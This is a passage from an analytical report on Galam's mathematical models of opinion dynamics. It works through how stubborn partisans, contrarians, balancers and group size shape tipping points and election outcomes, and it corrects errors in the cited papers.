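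Mathematicians call the remnant a "ghost" of the lost fixed points. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) and *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008) both give the general rule: the time needed to get through grows as one over the square root of the distance past the threshold. For groups of three with inflexibles on one side, this works out at roughly

3.7 / √(a − 0.1716)

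updates, or 22 at a = 0.20 and 41 at a = 0.18. The direct counts from a start at 20% to a majority are 15 and 32. They are lower because the formula covers the whole passage and these runs begin partway in and stop at one half. The difference between the two cases, about 18 updates, comes out right.

Two percentage points of inflexibles can therefore double the time A takes to win, and one point can decide whether A wins or remains a minority permanently. If A starts at 20% and its inflexibles make up 17% of the population (a = 0.17), its support rises slowly and stops just below 27%. With a = 0.18, A eventually wins everybody over. After ten updates, A has 25% support in the first case and 29% in the second, and a pollster would say in both cases that A had gained a little and was levelling off.

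An election held at that moment goes to B. Galam and Jacobs accept that fifteen updates may mean many months, but they understate how much this affects their main result. A side that is "certain to win" is certain only if the debate lasts long enough. The tipping point also depends on a long debate. With 17% inflexibles against B's 15%, A can in principle win from 47.5%, but it needs fourteen updates to reach a majority. If the campaign leaves time for only five, A must start at about 48.5%, slightly below the 50% it would need without any advantage.

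The speed of the flow also depends on where support starts. Galam and Jacobs describe the flow as very slow for b = 0.15 and x = 0.10, but in their example with these shares, support for A climbs from 48% to 62% in five updates. That example starts above the slow stretch, which lies around 35%. Starting from 30%, A needs ten updates to reach a majority.

Group size matters even more for the clock. Galam (2010), in *Collective beliefs and individual stubbornness in the dynamics of public debates*, studies a population that talks only in pairs. If divided pairs lean neither way, each update moves support a fixed fraction of the way towards a single attractor,

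p = a/(a + b)

With no majorities to amplify, the ratio of inflexibles decides everything, and there is no threshold. In his example A has 10% inflexibles, B has 20%, and A starts with 70% support:

0.700 → 0.645 → 0.598 → 0.558 → 0.525 → 0.496

Five updates overturn A's forty-point lead. With the same shares in groups of three, B is also certain to win eventually, because its ten-point lead in stubborn partisans exceeds the 9.2 points it needs. But A still has 68% after five updates and keeps its majority until the thirtieth, so an election held after five updates would have a different winner in each version.

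### Where inflexibles come from

In all these calculations a and b are given in advance and never change. In a 2010 paper, Galam proposes that people become inflexible because of something outside the discussion, such as a claim that science has settled the question. Everyone hears the claim, but only those who take it as final become inflexible. New findings can later undermine the claim and turn some of them back into floaters. Galam holds the tie-breaking bias k fixed, so campaigns can compete only over the share of inflexibles, and his example of such a struggle is global warming.

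The account explains why a camp might suddenly gain or lose inflexibles after a report or a scandal. It doesn't cover how people become stubborn more slowly, by repeating an opinion among others who share it. Martins and Galam (2012) examine that process in *The building up of individual inflexibility in opinion dynamics*.

In this model, each agent has a number whose sign shows its opinion, plus for A and minus for B, and whose size shows how firmly it holds that opinion. After a discussion, all members of the group add the number of A supporters in the group to their own number and subtract the number of B supporters. An ordinary agent starts at plus or minus one half, so it can change its mind after losing one argument. An initial inflexible starts 50 steps further from zero and would have to lose about fifty arguments to change its mind. Any agent can become more or less firm in its opinion,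 or switch sides.

In the main simulations, 10,000 agents met in 500,000 random groups of three, or about 150 meetings each. A began with 30% of the population, and B began with no stubborn supporters. Martins and Galam varied the proportion of A's supporters who started out stubborn. When it was 40%, or 12% of the population, everyone ended up supporting B. At 60%, the stubborn were still slowly giving in when the run stopped. At 80% they barely weakened, and at 95% they grew firmer.

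The inflexibles never won over the majority. The last of these runs starts with 28.5% of the population stubbornly for A and nobody stubbornly for B. In the equation of Galam and Jacobs, 17.2% would have been enough for total victory. Here the population stays divided because B's supporters agree with one another in the early meetings and become inflexible themselves before A's inflexibles can convert them.

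A short calculation shows why the stubborn minority survives. If an agent counts its own opinion along with those of its two companions, an A supporter moves on average by

1 + 2(2p − 1) = 4p − 1

per meeting. This is positive when A has more than 25% support, so such a minority hardens, and a smaller one softens. The result fits the runs that started at 30%: inflexibles amounting to 12% of the population gave way, 24% almost stood still, and 28.5% hardened. (The figure has nothing to do with the 25% threshold for equal shares.) In runs that started at 40%, a smaller number of inflexibles was enough for survival, since many of A's ordinary supporters had time to harden as well.

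A stubborn minority regains its power if each group can argue for up to five or nine rounds before giving up, or if agents leave their own opinions out of their counts. Leaving them out stops an agent from growing more confident whenever its companions disagree with each other. With that second change, every run ended in complete agreement, and a 40% minority could win even when groups argued only once. Inflexibles for B made winning harder, as in the equation. So did groups of four, in which ties left everyone unchanged, as long as agents counted their own opinions.

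Martins and Galam's simulations suggest that a stubborn minority overturns a majority if the majority's supporters stay persuadable long enough, which depends on how long people argue and how much weight they give to their own opinions. The effect of inflexibles therefore seems more conditional than the paper's conclusion that it is "rather robust". The psychological studies that Martins and Galam cite for slow changes of mind support the version of the model in which people count their own opinions, and that is the version in which it is hardest for a minority to win.

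### Shares that rise in defeat and fall in victory

Cheon and Galam (2018), in *Dynamical Galam model*, return to simple inflexibles, who never give way in a discussion, but let their number change. They assume that opposition strengthens extremists and success weakens them. When the majority of a group of three goes against an inflexible, the number of inflexibles on the inflexible's side grows by a factor 1 + f. When the group goes the inflexible's way, that number shrinks by a factor 1 − g. In a group of three floaters who all agree, one member becomes an inflexible for the opposite side with probability h.

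For A's inflexibles, leaving the new arrivals aside, this gives

a' = a[(1 + f)(1 − p)² + (1 − g)(1 − (1 − p)²)]

because an inflexible for A faces a hostile majority with chance (1 − p)². Their share holds steady when (1 − p)² = g/(f + g). If the two rates are equal, that means (1 − p)² = 1/2, so A sits at 29.3% support, exactly where the tipping point and the lower attractor merged in the fixed-share model. The steady share of inflexibles is (3 − 2√2)/(1 + f), a little under the old threshold of 17.2%. Cheon and Galam present this as the critical value turning into a fixed point of the new system. It does so only for equal rates and h = 0, and other rates put the resting point elsewhere.

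Behaviour near the resting point depends mostly on g, the rate at which success softens inflexibles. With f = 0.10, g = 0.45 and h = 0.25, support swings less and less and settles at about 65 to 35 in favour of one side. With f = 0.10, g = 0.31 and h = 0.15, the swings never die out, and for many starting points the majority changes hands repeatedly. The losing side gains inflexibles until they carry it past one half, then loses them once in power while its rival begins to gain its own. Quick softening leaves the winners with few inflexibles to feed the next swing, so the system settles, while slow softening makes it overshoot. Cheon and Galam find that the change between these two regimes is abrupt, and that near it support wanders for a long time before settling.

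For small f, with g = f and h close to zero, Cheon and Galam estimate that one side keeps its majority for about 12.8/√f updates before the other takes over. At f = 0.10 that is roughly 40 updates, so a full cycle takes about 80. Power would change hands and return within three months if an update takes a day, and within seven years if it takes a month. The longer cycle seems realistic for politics, but nothing in the model supports choosing a month over a day, and Cheon and Galam call the model unsuited to real data in its present form.

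## What the equations say about contrarians

A contrarian opposes whichever side has just won the argument, while an inflexible resists only the other side. Galam took the idea from finance, where contrarian investors bet against the prevailing opinion, and added it to his model in his 2003 preprint, *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*. Contrarians vote like everyone else, then take the losing side after leaving the group, whatever they thought beforehand.

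Let c be the share of contrarians and m the share of groups of three that A wins. The floaters-only equation, multiplied out, gives m = 3p² − 2p³. Of the people who leave an A group, a share 1 − c keep A. Of those who leave a B group, a share c take up A. Adding the two gives

p' = (1 − c)m + c(1 − m) = (1 − 2c)(3p² − 2p³) + c

Suppose again that 1,350 of the 3,000 agents support A. After the vote, 1,276 agents are in A groups and 1,724 are in B groups. If c = 0.10, about 128 agents defect from A to B and 172 from B to A, so A ends the round with about 1,320 supporters. Contrarians help the smaller side because the same fraction of each side defects, and the larger side has more agents.

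The same equation also describes a population with no contrarians in which a share 2c of the agents ignore the discussion and toss a coin. Half of them choose A, which adds c to A's share, and everyone else follows the majority, which adds (1 − 2c)m. So 10% contrarians have exactly the same effect as 20% coin-tossers, which matters for the comparison with random noise below.

### From two attractors to one

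Measured by A's distance d from one half, the equation becomes

d' = (1 − 2c)(3d/2 − 2d³)

One half (d = 0) is always a fixed point, and the slope there is 1.5(1 − 2c). The other fixed points are

p = 1/2 ± √[3/4 − 1/(2 − 4c)]

They exist only while c is at most 1/6. With 10% contrarians they are 0.146 and 0.854.

| Contrarians (c) | Slope at 1/2 | Final support of the winner | Final support of the loser | Support after five updates from 0.45 |
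|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.689 | 0.311 | 0.44 |
| 1/6 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The losing side always ends up larger than the share of contrarians. If everyone starts out supporting B and c = 0.10, a tenth of the population defects to A in the first round. In the second round, a few of these defectors land in the same group and win it, which raises A's share to 12%. It then rises to 13% and eventually levels off at 14.6%.

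Below one sixth, the side that starts ahead still wins, but by less and more slowly. From 0.45 with 10% contrarians, support for A runs

0.45 → 0.44 → 0.43 → 0.41 → 0.40 → 0.38

(The preprint gives 0.42 for the third update, where the equation gives 0.415.) With contrarians, A's support takes 17 updates to fall to 0.15, whereas without them it reaches zero in 8. B would win an election held after two updates by 57 to 43 instead of 61 to 39.

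When contrarians reach one sixth of the population, the two attractors merge at one half, which changes from a tipping point to the only attractor. Any lead then shrinks, and small accidents on the day decide an election held late enough in the debate. Galam concluded that near-ties would become common in modern democracies, a prediction that a later section compares with actual elections.

But the drift to fifty-fifty can be very slow. With 20% contrarians, the gap between the sides shrinks by only about a tenth per update, so a party that starts at 30% has 40% after five updates and would still lose by a landslide. With exactly one sixth contrarians, halving a five-point deficit would take about 450 updates. The last column of the table suggests that in a campaign of ordinary length, contrarians mostly keep support close to the opening poll. Populations with 15% and 20% contrarians have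 opposite long-run outcomes, but after five updates they are three points apart.

Individuals keep changing sides after the totals settle. In each update, a share c + (1 − 2c)p(1 − p) of the population switches, which is 35% at fifty-fifty when c = 0.20. Having 25% inflexibles on each side also produces a permanent tie, but then only 12.5% switch per update in groups of three. Galam therefore calls the contrarian tie fluid, whereas he called the inflexible tie frozen.

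### The threshold for larger groups

For a group of any odd size, m is the chance that A has a majority in it, and the rest of the derivation stays as it was. Contrarians multiply the slope at one half by 1 − 2c. The tie becomes an attractor when this product falls to 1, so the threshold is

c = (1 − 1/slope)/2

where "slope" means the slope of the basic rule at one half, without contrarians.

| Group size r | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | very large |
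|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the basic rule at 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 2.19 | 2.46 | unlimited |
| Contrarians needed for a tie | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.271 | 0.297 | 0.5 |

Larger groups amplify a lead more strongly, so it takes more contrarians to cancel the amplification. The preprint of *Contrarian deterministic effects on opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2004) gives a threshold of 0.33 for groups of five and 0.30 for groups of nine, although the threshold should rise with group size. Its general formula also has 2c − 1 instead of 1 − 2c, which would make support for A negative in a population without contrarians. The published version gives thresholds of 1/6, 0.23 and 0.30 for groups of three, five and nine, and 1/2 in the limit of very large groups. *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* corrects the sign but repeats the 0.33.

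### When most people are contrarians

If c is above one half, most people leave every group holding the opinion that lost there. A lead for A then becomes a lead for B in the next round, and the slope at one half is negative. Toth and Galam work an example with c = 0.6, starting from almost no support for A:

0.02 → 0.60 → 0.47 → 0.51 → 0.50

The swings die out here. To see when they last, compare c with 1 − c. Swapping one for the other reverses the sign of 1 − 2c and changes nothing else, so support lands at the same distance from one half, on the other side. The series for c = 0.90 is therefore the series for c = 0.10 with every second value mirrored:

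0.45 → 0.56 → 0.43 → 0.59 → 0.40 → 0.62

With 90% contrarians (c = 0.9), a small swing in support grows into a permanent one between 0.15 and 0.85. This mirrors the case of 10% contrarians, where a small lead grows. Leads grow when contrarians make up less than one sixth of the population, so swings grow when they make up more than five sixths. Galam treats the permanent swing as a recent discovery, but *Asymmetric contrarians in opinion dynamics* (Galam and Cheon, 2019) had already plotted it for c = 0.9.

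It seems implausible that five in six voters would contradict every group they have just left. *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* restricts c, the proportion of contrarians, to less than one half, on the grounds that contrarians by definition oppose what most people do.

### A passing mood or a lasting trait

So far, every agent has had the same chance c of acting as a contrarian in each round, whatever it did the round before. Alternatively, a fixed set of agents could be contrarians for life. The two assumptions lead to the same equation only for the first update, although Galam writes in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* (July 2026) that their equations are identical.

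However, an agent's own vote helps decide its group's majority. As in the single-agent derivation of the basic equation, a member who holds A ends up in an A group with probability p² + 2p(1 − p), and one who holds B with probability p². If u is the share of contrarians who hold A, then a share p² + 2p(1 − p)u of contrarians are in A groups. This equals m only if u = p, that is, if contrarians hold A exactly as often as everyone else. After one round they no longer do, since most of them have just left the leading side.

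Permanent contrarians then partly undo their own opposition. When A leads, they tend to arrive at the next group with B, their votes help B to win there, and having won they defect to A. Starting from 60% for A with c = 0.20, the two versions part company at the second update:

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrariness as a mood | 0.600 | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.571 |
| Contrariness as a lasting trait | 0.600 | 0.589 | 0.625 | 0.637 |

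A's lead disappears in the top row, but in the bottom row it grows until A has about 81%. Calculating the slopes for the two sub-populations together gives a threshold of 3/8, or 37.5%, for permanent contrarians. That is more than twice the usual figure and would be a high share in any country. The claim that one contrarian in six is enough to produce a tie therefore holds when people are contrary occasionally, but not when contrariness is a fixed trait.

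### Opposing the leader in the polls

Galam's contrarian reacts to the few people at the table. Borghesi and Galam (2006), in *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming*, considered contrarians who react to the whole country. While A leads nationally, a share c of A's supporters defect to B after each round of discussion, and nobody defects the other way. Once B leads, the defections reverse. While A is ahead, then,

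p' = (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³)

and the fixed points above one half are

p = [3 ± √(9 − 8/(1 − c))]/4

which exist only up to c = 1/9. That is a lower threshold than one sixth, because these contrarians all push in the same direction. Galam's original contrarians partly cancel out, since those who leave B groups strengthen A.

Even below the threshold a lead is no longer safe. With c = 0.10 the formula gives an attractor at 5/6 and a tipping point at 2/3, so A keeps its majority only if it starts with more than two thirds. A smaller lead disappears, and then the lead keeps changing hands:

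0.55 → 0.52 → 0.47 → 0.51 → 0.47 → 0.51

Support stays in a band from (1 − c)/2 to (1 + c)/2, here 45% to 55%. Its movement within the band is chaotic in the mathematical sense. The equation contains nothing random, but its slope is above 1, so even the smallest difference between two starting points grows until the two series are unrelated. Above c = 1/9, every debate ends in the band, whatever its start. Above roughly c = 0.3, the movement becomes regular again, and the two sides take turns holding the majority.

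The chaos depends on the rule changing abruptly when support crosses one half. A lead of a tenth of a point, too small for any poll to detect, sets off the same defections as a lead of twenty points. If contrarians relied on real polls, with their sampling errors, they would disagree about who was leading a close race, and many of their defections would cancel out.

Borghesi and Galam also let the chance of defecting rise in proportion to an opinion's national support, so that it is c times p for A and c times 1 − p for B. The two attractors still merge into one, now at c = 1/5. Each side has half the population at that point, so the actual chance of defecting is only 10%. This is lower than one sixth because the larger camp now has a higher defection rate as well as more people.

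### Having fewer contrarians than the other side

All these rules treat A and B alike. Galam and Cheon drop this assumption. Some opinions, they suggest, belong to a way of thinking that encourages people to challenge whatever prevails, so contrariness may go with the opinion rather than the person. Let cA be the chance that someone leaving an A group defects to B, and cB the chance that someone leaving a B group defects to A. Then

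p' = (1 − cA)m + cB(1 − m)

When 8% of A's supporters and 10% of B's are contrarians (cA = 0.08, cB = 0.10), A needs 46% at the start to win. Its support then settles at 89%, whereas B's settles at 85% if B wins. When the contrarian shares are 20% and 22%, there is a single attractor, with A at 57%, so A wins from any starting point.

A two-point difference in contrarians turns a certain tie into a fourteen-point victory, and the tie returns only if the two shares are exactly equal. Galam and Cheon conclude that a party should aim for slightly fewer contrarians than its rival. The result also poses a problem for the prediction of hung elections, which requires many contrarians in nearly equal shares on both sides, because nobody had measured either share.

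The size of the effect also depends on details that made no difference when the shares were equal. In the equation above, people first adopt their group's view, and their chance of defecting depends on this new view. If that chance depends instead on the opinion they brought to the discussion, shares of 20% and 22% give A 54%. If, in addition, contrarians defect only when they began on the majority side of their group, and otherwise give in like floaters, A gets 64%. Contrarians defect less often in this last version, so the symmetric threshold rises to 20%. The example is barely above that threshold, where small advantages have the largest effect.

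Galam and Cheon noticed that, paradoxically, in the version that gives 54%, more contrarians among A's supporters slightly increase its support when A is unpopular. A contrarian who holds A and finds the group against it goes on holding A, just as an inflexible would. Galam and Cheon consider only groups that split two to one, and find the effect when A has less than one third support. The limit is lower when unanimous groups are included. After a discussion, a contrarian supporter still holds A if B won, which has probability (1 − p)², while a floater still holds A if A won. The contrarian is therefore more likely than the floater to keep holding A when (1 − p)² exceeds one half, which happens when A has less than 29.3% support.

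### Narrow majorities and unanimous ones

Opposing a 2–1 majority is different from opposing a unanimous group, so Toth and Galam gave each size of majority its own chance of defection. They expected this chance to vary in opposite ways in the model's two uses. In a hierarchy of elections, a representative is more likely to get away with betraying the voters after a close vote. In a discussion, a large majority may provoke contrarians more than a small one.

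In April 2026, Galam returned to groups of three, with a chance c₂ of defecting after a two-to-one vote and c₃ after a unanimous one. The slope at one half is then 1.5(1 − c₂ − c₃), and the tie becomes an attractor when c₂ + c₃ reaches 1/3. The two chances affect the slope equally because in an evenly divided population two-to-one groups are three times as common as unanimous ones, but the margin in a unanimous group is three times as large.

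In the three populations below, the chances add up to 0.20, so a small lead grows at the same rate in all of them, but support can end up at different levels.

| Chance after a 2–1 vote | Chance after a 3–0 vote | Final support of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.854 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.789 |

Contrarians who object only to narrow majorities can't prevent unanimity, because divided groups become rare as one opinion spreads. Contrarians who object to unanimous groups act more often as agreement grows, so a minority survives.

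Galam concludes from this landscape that the leading side should reduce contrariness of every kind. He advises the trailing side to encourage it until the two chances pass the 1/3 line, where certain defeat becomes an even chance of winning. This advice assumes that the debate lasts long enough for the lead to disappear, which takes a very long time just past the line.

Groups of five have three sizes of majority, and the equation can then have five fixed points instead of three. Suppose people defect only after four-to-one votes, with a chance of 30%. When almost everyone holds B, a supporter of A usually faces four opponents. After the vote, each of the five members takes A with a chance of 30%, so one supporter becomes 1.5 on average. Unanimity is therefore unstable, and a single dissenter is enough to start A's share growing until it reaches 12.7%. If people instead defect only after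 three-to-two votes, with a chance of 80%, there are attractors at 0, 1/2 and 1, and tipping points at 27.6% and 72.4%. A party that starts at 60% then falls back to a tie, and only one that starts above 72.4% wins.

Toth and Galam hope such results will help explain events that one person sets off by acting against the group. The four-to-one example fits that description well. The other example is more of a mathematical curiosity because it requires at least 70% of people to reject every narrow majority.

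### Opposing only the stubborn

Cheon and Morimoto (2015), in *Balancer effects in opinion dynamics*, use the term balancers for people who object more to fanatics than to majorities. If a group contains an inflexible, a balancer takes the opposite side to the inflexible. Otherwise, it follows the majority like a floater. The rule assumes that people can recognise an inflexible, which Cheon and Morimoto find natural in a discussion and plausible even in large votes, where people often notice vested interests.

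Let only A have inflexibles, with share a as before, and let s be the share of balancers. Cheon and Morimoto assume that balancers start every round with opinion B. One of them would then go over to A if both companions held A, but refuses if at least one of the two is an inflexible. The chance of that is p² − (p − a)², or 2ap − a². The equation for one-sided inflexibles therefore loses a single term:

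p' = −2p³ + (3 + a)p² − 2ap + a − s(2ap − a²)

A simulation of 240 agents in groups of three, run for 200 updates, closely matched the equations, even where the assumption about balancers is doubtful.

| Balancers (s) | Inflexibles that make A certain to win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2% |
| 0.10 | 18.8% |
| 0.20 | 21.0% |
| 0.30 | 24.7% |

Balancers protect the initial majority against a stubborn minority, but only slightly. Making 10% of the population balancers raises the threshold the minority must pass by 1.6 points. The behaviour changes at about 36% balancers and 30% inflexibles (the paper swaps these two values, as its own formula shows). With more balancers than that, extra inflexibles hurt their own side. If half the population are balancers, A can't win once its inflexibles exceed about 16%, and with 30% inflexibles it ends near 35% whatever its initial support. Cheon and Morimoto call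 this overkill and compare it to an opposition that beats a majority backed by vested interests. Ordinary contrarians who treat both sides alike can't produce this effect, because they can at most bring a minority level with the majority.

### Are contrarians just noise?

To a physicist, contrarians seem to do to a majority what heat does to a magnet. The atoms of a magnet tend to line up with their neighbours, but heat makes some of them point out of line at random, and above a certain temperature the magnet loses its magnetism. *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* cites a study that recast contrarians as a temperature. In July 2026, Galam argued that the resemblance between contrarians and heat is superficial.

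His argument depends on detailed balance. Three towns joined by roads would have it if, on every road, as many people travelled one way as the other. Each town's population would then stay steady. The populations could also stay steady without detailed balance, if people circulated from the first town to the second, on to the third and back to the first, with one-way traffic on each road. Any system in thermal equilibrium has detailed balance, and a film of it would look equally natural run backwards.

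The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov devised a test for detailed balance. It compares the product of the chances of the steps around a loop of states in one direction with the product in the other. If the products differ, detailed balance is impossible. Galam applies the test to a group of three that passes through the states ABB, AAB and BBB. The chances below are for c = 0.10.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance |
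|---|---|---|
| ABB to AAB | two members act as contrarians, one conforms | 0.009 |
| AAB to BBB | all three act as contrarians | 0.001 |
| BBB to ABB | one acts as a contrarian, two conform | 0.081 |
| *The other way round* | | |
| ABB to BBB | all three conform | 0.729 |
| BBB to AAB | two act as contrarians, one conforms | 0.009 |
| AAB to ABB | two act as contrarians, one conforms | 0.009 |

The second product is 81 times the first. In general the ratio is [(1 − c)/c]², which equals 1 only at c = 1/2. Even when the average number of A supporters is steady, the group keeps circulating through its states, more often in one direction than the other. Galam concludes that no temperature can describe the group.

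If only one group member updates at a time, the loops pass the test, although the equation for p is the same. Galam still counts this version as out of equilibrium, because reshuffling makes opinions independent, which is incompatible with detailed balance. Neither the equation for p nor any series of polls can show whether the model is in equilibrium.

The calculation is correct, but it proves the result only for a population of three. The loop describes the same three people meeting repeatedly, whereas in the model every group breaks up after one discussion. Galam asserts the result for a large, reshuffled population without a separate calculation.

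Contrarians differ from heat in a magnet, which is a special kind of noise. An atom in the magnet is less likely to point the opposite way from its neighbours the more strongly they agree, while a contrarian's chance of opposing the group is c whatever the vote was. In the equations, though, contrarians are equivalent to people who sometimes make up their minds at random. An agent who tosses a coin in 20% of discussions and otherwise follows the majority always has the same chances of ending with A or B as one who acts as a contrarian in 10%, so both would fail Galam's test in the same way. Galam describes contrarian behaviour as deliberate and heat as passive, but the equations don't represent intentions. Even a complete record of who switched sides and when would not separate rebels from the undecided, so a researcher would have to ask people why they switched.

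## Stubborn partisans, contrarians and ties in one equation

This report has so far treated each effect alone, but a real electorate would contain both stubborn partisans and contrarians, and some of its conversations would end in ties. Jacobs and Galam (2019) combined stubborn partisans and contrarians in groups of up to three in *Two-opinions-dynamics generated by inflexibles and non-contrarian and contrarian floaters*, which first circulated as a preprint in 2008.

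### Inflexibles and contrarians together

Inflexibles make up shares a and b of the population, as before, and everyone else is a floater. In each round, a fraction cA of the floaters who hold A, and cB of those who hold B, act as contrarians. These are fractions of floaters only, so if 20% of the population is inflexible and cA = cB = 0.10, contrarians are 8% of everyone. Contrarians are redrawn each round, so a floater can be a contrarian in one round and not in the next.

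The equation for groups of three follows from what can happen to one floater. A floater who holds A ends up in a B group only if both companions hold B, which has chance (1 − p)². A floater who holds B ends up in an A group with chance p². Ordinary floaters keep the group's view and contrarians reverse it, so

p' = a + (p − a)[(1 − cA)(1 − (1 − p)²) + cA(1 − p)²] + (1 − b − p)[(1 − cB)p² + cB(1 − p²)]

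If the two sides have equal shares of inflexibles (a = b) and of contrarians (cA = cB = c), one half is always a fixed point, and the slope there is

(1.5 − 2a)(1 − 2c)

The first factor is the slope with inflexibles alone, and the second is the factor by which contrarians reduce any slope. Since the two multiply, each group needs fewer members to produce a tie when the other is present.

| Inflexibles on each side | Contrarians among floaters that force a tie | The same contrarians as a share of everyone | Contrarians among floaters that make the lead alternate for ever |
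|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 12.9% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 88.5% |
| 15% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 95.5% |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | never |

Below the threshold in the second column, there are three fixed points and the side that starts ahead wins. With 10% inflexibles on each side and 5% of floaters contrarian, that side ends with 81% support. Between the values in the second and fourth columns, the only fixed point is an attractor at one half. Above the value in the fourth column, support alternates indefinitely between two levels, and the majority switches sides at every update.

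When the sides differ, there can again be one fixed point or three, and small differences determine which. Jacobs and Galam plotted several cases with 10% inflexibles on each side. If 10% of the floaters on both sides are contrary, the starting majority wins by 66 to 34. If 5% of A's floaters and 15% of B's are contrary, A ends at 80% from any start.

The two advantages can also cancel each other. Suppose A has 11% inflexibles against B's 10%, and 5% of B's floaters are contrary. The extra point of inflexibles gives A a tipping point below one half. If 6.4% of A's floaters are contrary, the tipping point returns to one half. One extra inflexible per hundred people therefore offsets about 1.4 extra contrarians per hundred floaters.

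In the 2008 preprint, Jacobs and Galam suggested that alternating wins by Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton in that year's Democratic primaries might point to "considerable fractions of contrarians" on both sides. In the equation, lasting alternation requires more than 83% of floaters to be contrarians, and this threshold rises with the number of inflexibles. The equation also describes one population changing its mind, whereas successive primaries take place in different states with different voters.

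### One formula for any group size

*Tipping points in opinion dynamics* (Galam and Cheon, 2020) added ties and arbitrary group sizes. Its formula has five parameters: the tie-breaking bias k, the inflexible shares a and b, the contrarian fraction c among floaters (now the same for both sides), and the group size r. The derivation sums over every possible number of inflexibles in a group, but most of the sum simplifies.

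Take a group with μ holders of B, where A wins, either outright or by the tie rule. Everyone in it ends with A except B's inflexibles. A randomly chosen holder of B is inflexible with probability b/(1 − p), so on average the group contains μb/(1 − p) of them. As a fraction of the group, A therefore gets

1 − μb/[r(1 − p)]

If A loses in a group with μ holders of A, only A's inflexibles keep the opinion, and by the same reasoning they average a fraction μa/(rp) of the group. The support for A after the discussions, but before contrarians act, is P, the sum of the fractions for all groups, each multiplied by the chance of that group. For tied groups, the sum also weights the fraction by k when A wins and by 1 − k when B wins.

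At that moment a share P − a of the population are floaters holding A, and 1 − P − b are floaters holding B. A fraction c of each then changes sides, which gives

p' = (1 − 2c)P + c(1 + a − b)

The journal version of *Tipping Points in Opinion Dynamics* (2020) omits an *a* from the line before this one, but the final formula is correct. Galam and Cheon derive this step by treating contrarians as floaters who flip at random, which is hard to reconcile with Galam's later insistence that contrarians are not noise.

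For a mixture of group sizes, one averages the results for each size, as in the 2002 model. For a single size, the formula gives the two inflexible thresholds of the earlier section for larger groups:

| Group size r | Inflexibles that make A certain to win if B has none | Inflexibles on each side that force a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 21.0% | 29.2% |
| 7 | 23.6% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 25.4% | 33.4% |

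(For groups of nine, Galam and Cheon print 0.2452 in the first column, but their formula gives 0.254.) Both thresholds approach 50% very slowly as groups grow, and are still near 33% and 40% in groups of about fifty. The results for groups of three are therefore a fair guide to conversations of any realistic size, though they understate the number of partisans required.

Galam and Cheon state that the equation never has more than three fixed points between 0 and 1. They base this on trying cases and "hand waving arguments", and say a proof is still missing.

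### Groups of four, term by term

Groups of four are the smallest in which majorities and ties both matter. The table below shows the counting without contrarians. Its last column uses p = 0.40, a = b = 0.30 and k = 0.51.

| Group | Chance | Share of the population that leaves with A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A | p⁴ | p⁴ | 0.026 |
| 3 A, 1 B | 4p³(1 − p) | 4p³(1 − p) − bp³ | 0.134 |
| 2 A, 2 B, tie goes to A | 6kp²(1 − p)² | 6kp²(1 − p)² − 3bkp²(1 − p) | 0.132 |
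| 2 A, 2 B, tie goes to B | 6(1 − k)p²(1 − p)² | 3a(1 − k)p(1 − p)² | 0.064 |
| 1 A, 3 B | 4p(1 − p)³ | a(1 − p)³ | 0.065 |
| 4 B | (1 − p)⁴ | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, one of the four people holds B and is inflexible with probability b/(1 − p), which gives ¼ × 4p³(1 − p) × b/(1 − p) = bp³. In the third row, two of the four hold B and each is inflexible with the same probability, which gives ½ × 6kp²(1 − p)² × b/(1 − p) = 3bkp²(1 − p). The fourth and fifth rows include A's inflexibles in the same way.

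Adding the third column gives the new support p', which is 0.42 in the example. Among 4,000 agents, A starts with 1,600 supporters, 1,200 of them inflexible, and ends the round with 1,682. *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* uses this equation for its forecast, which a later section examines, and also works through several cases that are not specific to the United States.

In the first pair, ties are fair (k = 1/2) and only A has inflexibles. With 8% inflexibles, the fixed points are 0.093, 0.44 and 1. With 16%, only the fixed point at 1 remains, so A wins from any start if the debate lasts long enough. Starting from 40% support, A falls to 32% after four updates with 8% inflexibles but rises to 53% with 16%. Starting from 20% support with 16% inflexibles, A needs 26 updates to reach a majority.

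Prejudice and stubbornness can also work together. Galam and Cheon start A at 25% in groups of four, let it win every tie (k = 1), and give it 20% inflexibles:

0.25 → 0.35 → 0.49 → 0.69

A would need six updates to reach a majority with the ties alone, and thirteen with the inflexibles alone in groups of three.

They then give the 20% inflexibles to B instead. A falls from 25% to 23% in the first update, and Galam and Cheon conclude that B's inflexibles overcome the full benefit of the prejudice. That is true of a start at 25%, but only because 25% lies between the old tipping point of 23.2% and the new one of 29%. If A starts at 30%, it still wins and ends with 79% of the population, almost everyone except B's inflexibles.

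The second pair in *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* is much more sensitive to small changes. A has 30% inflexibles and a tiny advantage in ties, k = 0.51. If B also has 30% inflexibles, there is a single attractor, which Galam puts at 0.51. Raising B's share to 31% moves the attractor to 0.49, so B wins instead of A.

Both populations approach these values slowly. If A starts at 40%, it has 46.9% after five updates in the first population and 46.0% in the second, so B wins an election held then in either case. A takes about thirteen updates to reach 50% in the first population. If A starts at 50%, it has 50.5% after five updates in the first population and 49.4% in the second. The extra percentage point of inflexibles therefore changes the winner only when the race is already very close or the campaign is very long.

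### Prejudice against contrarians

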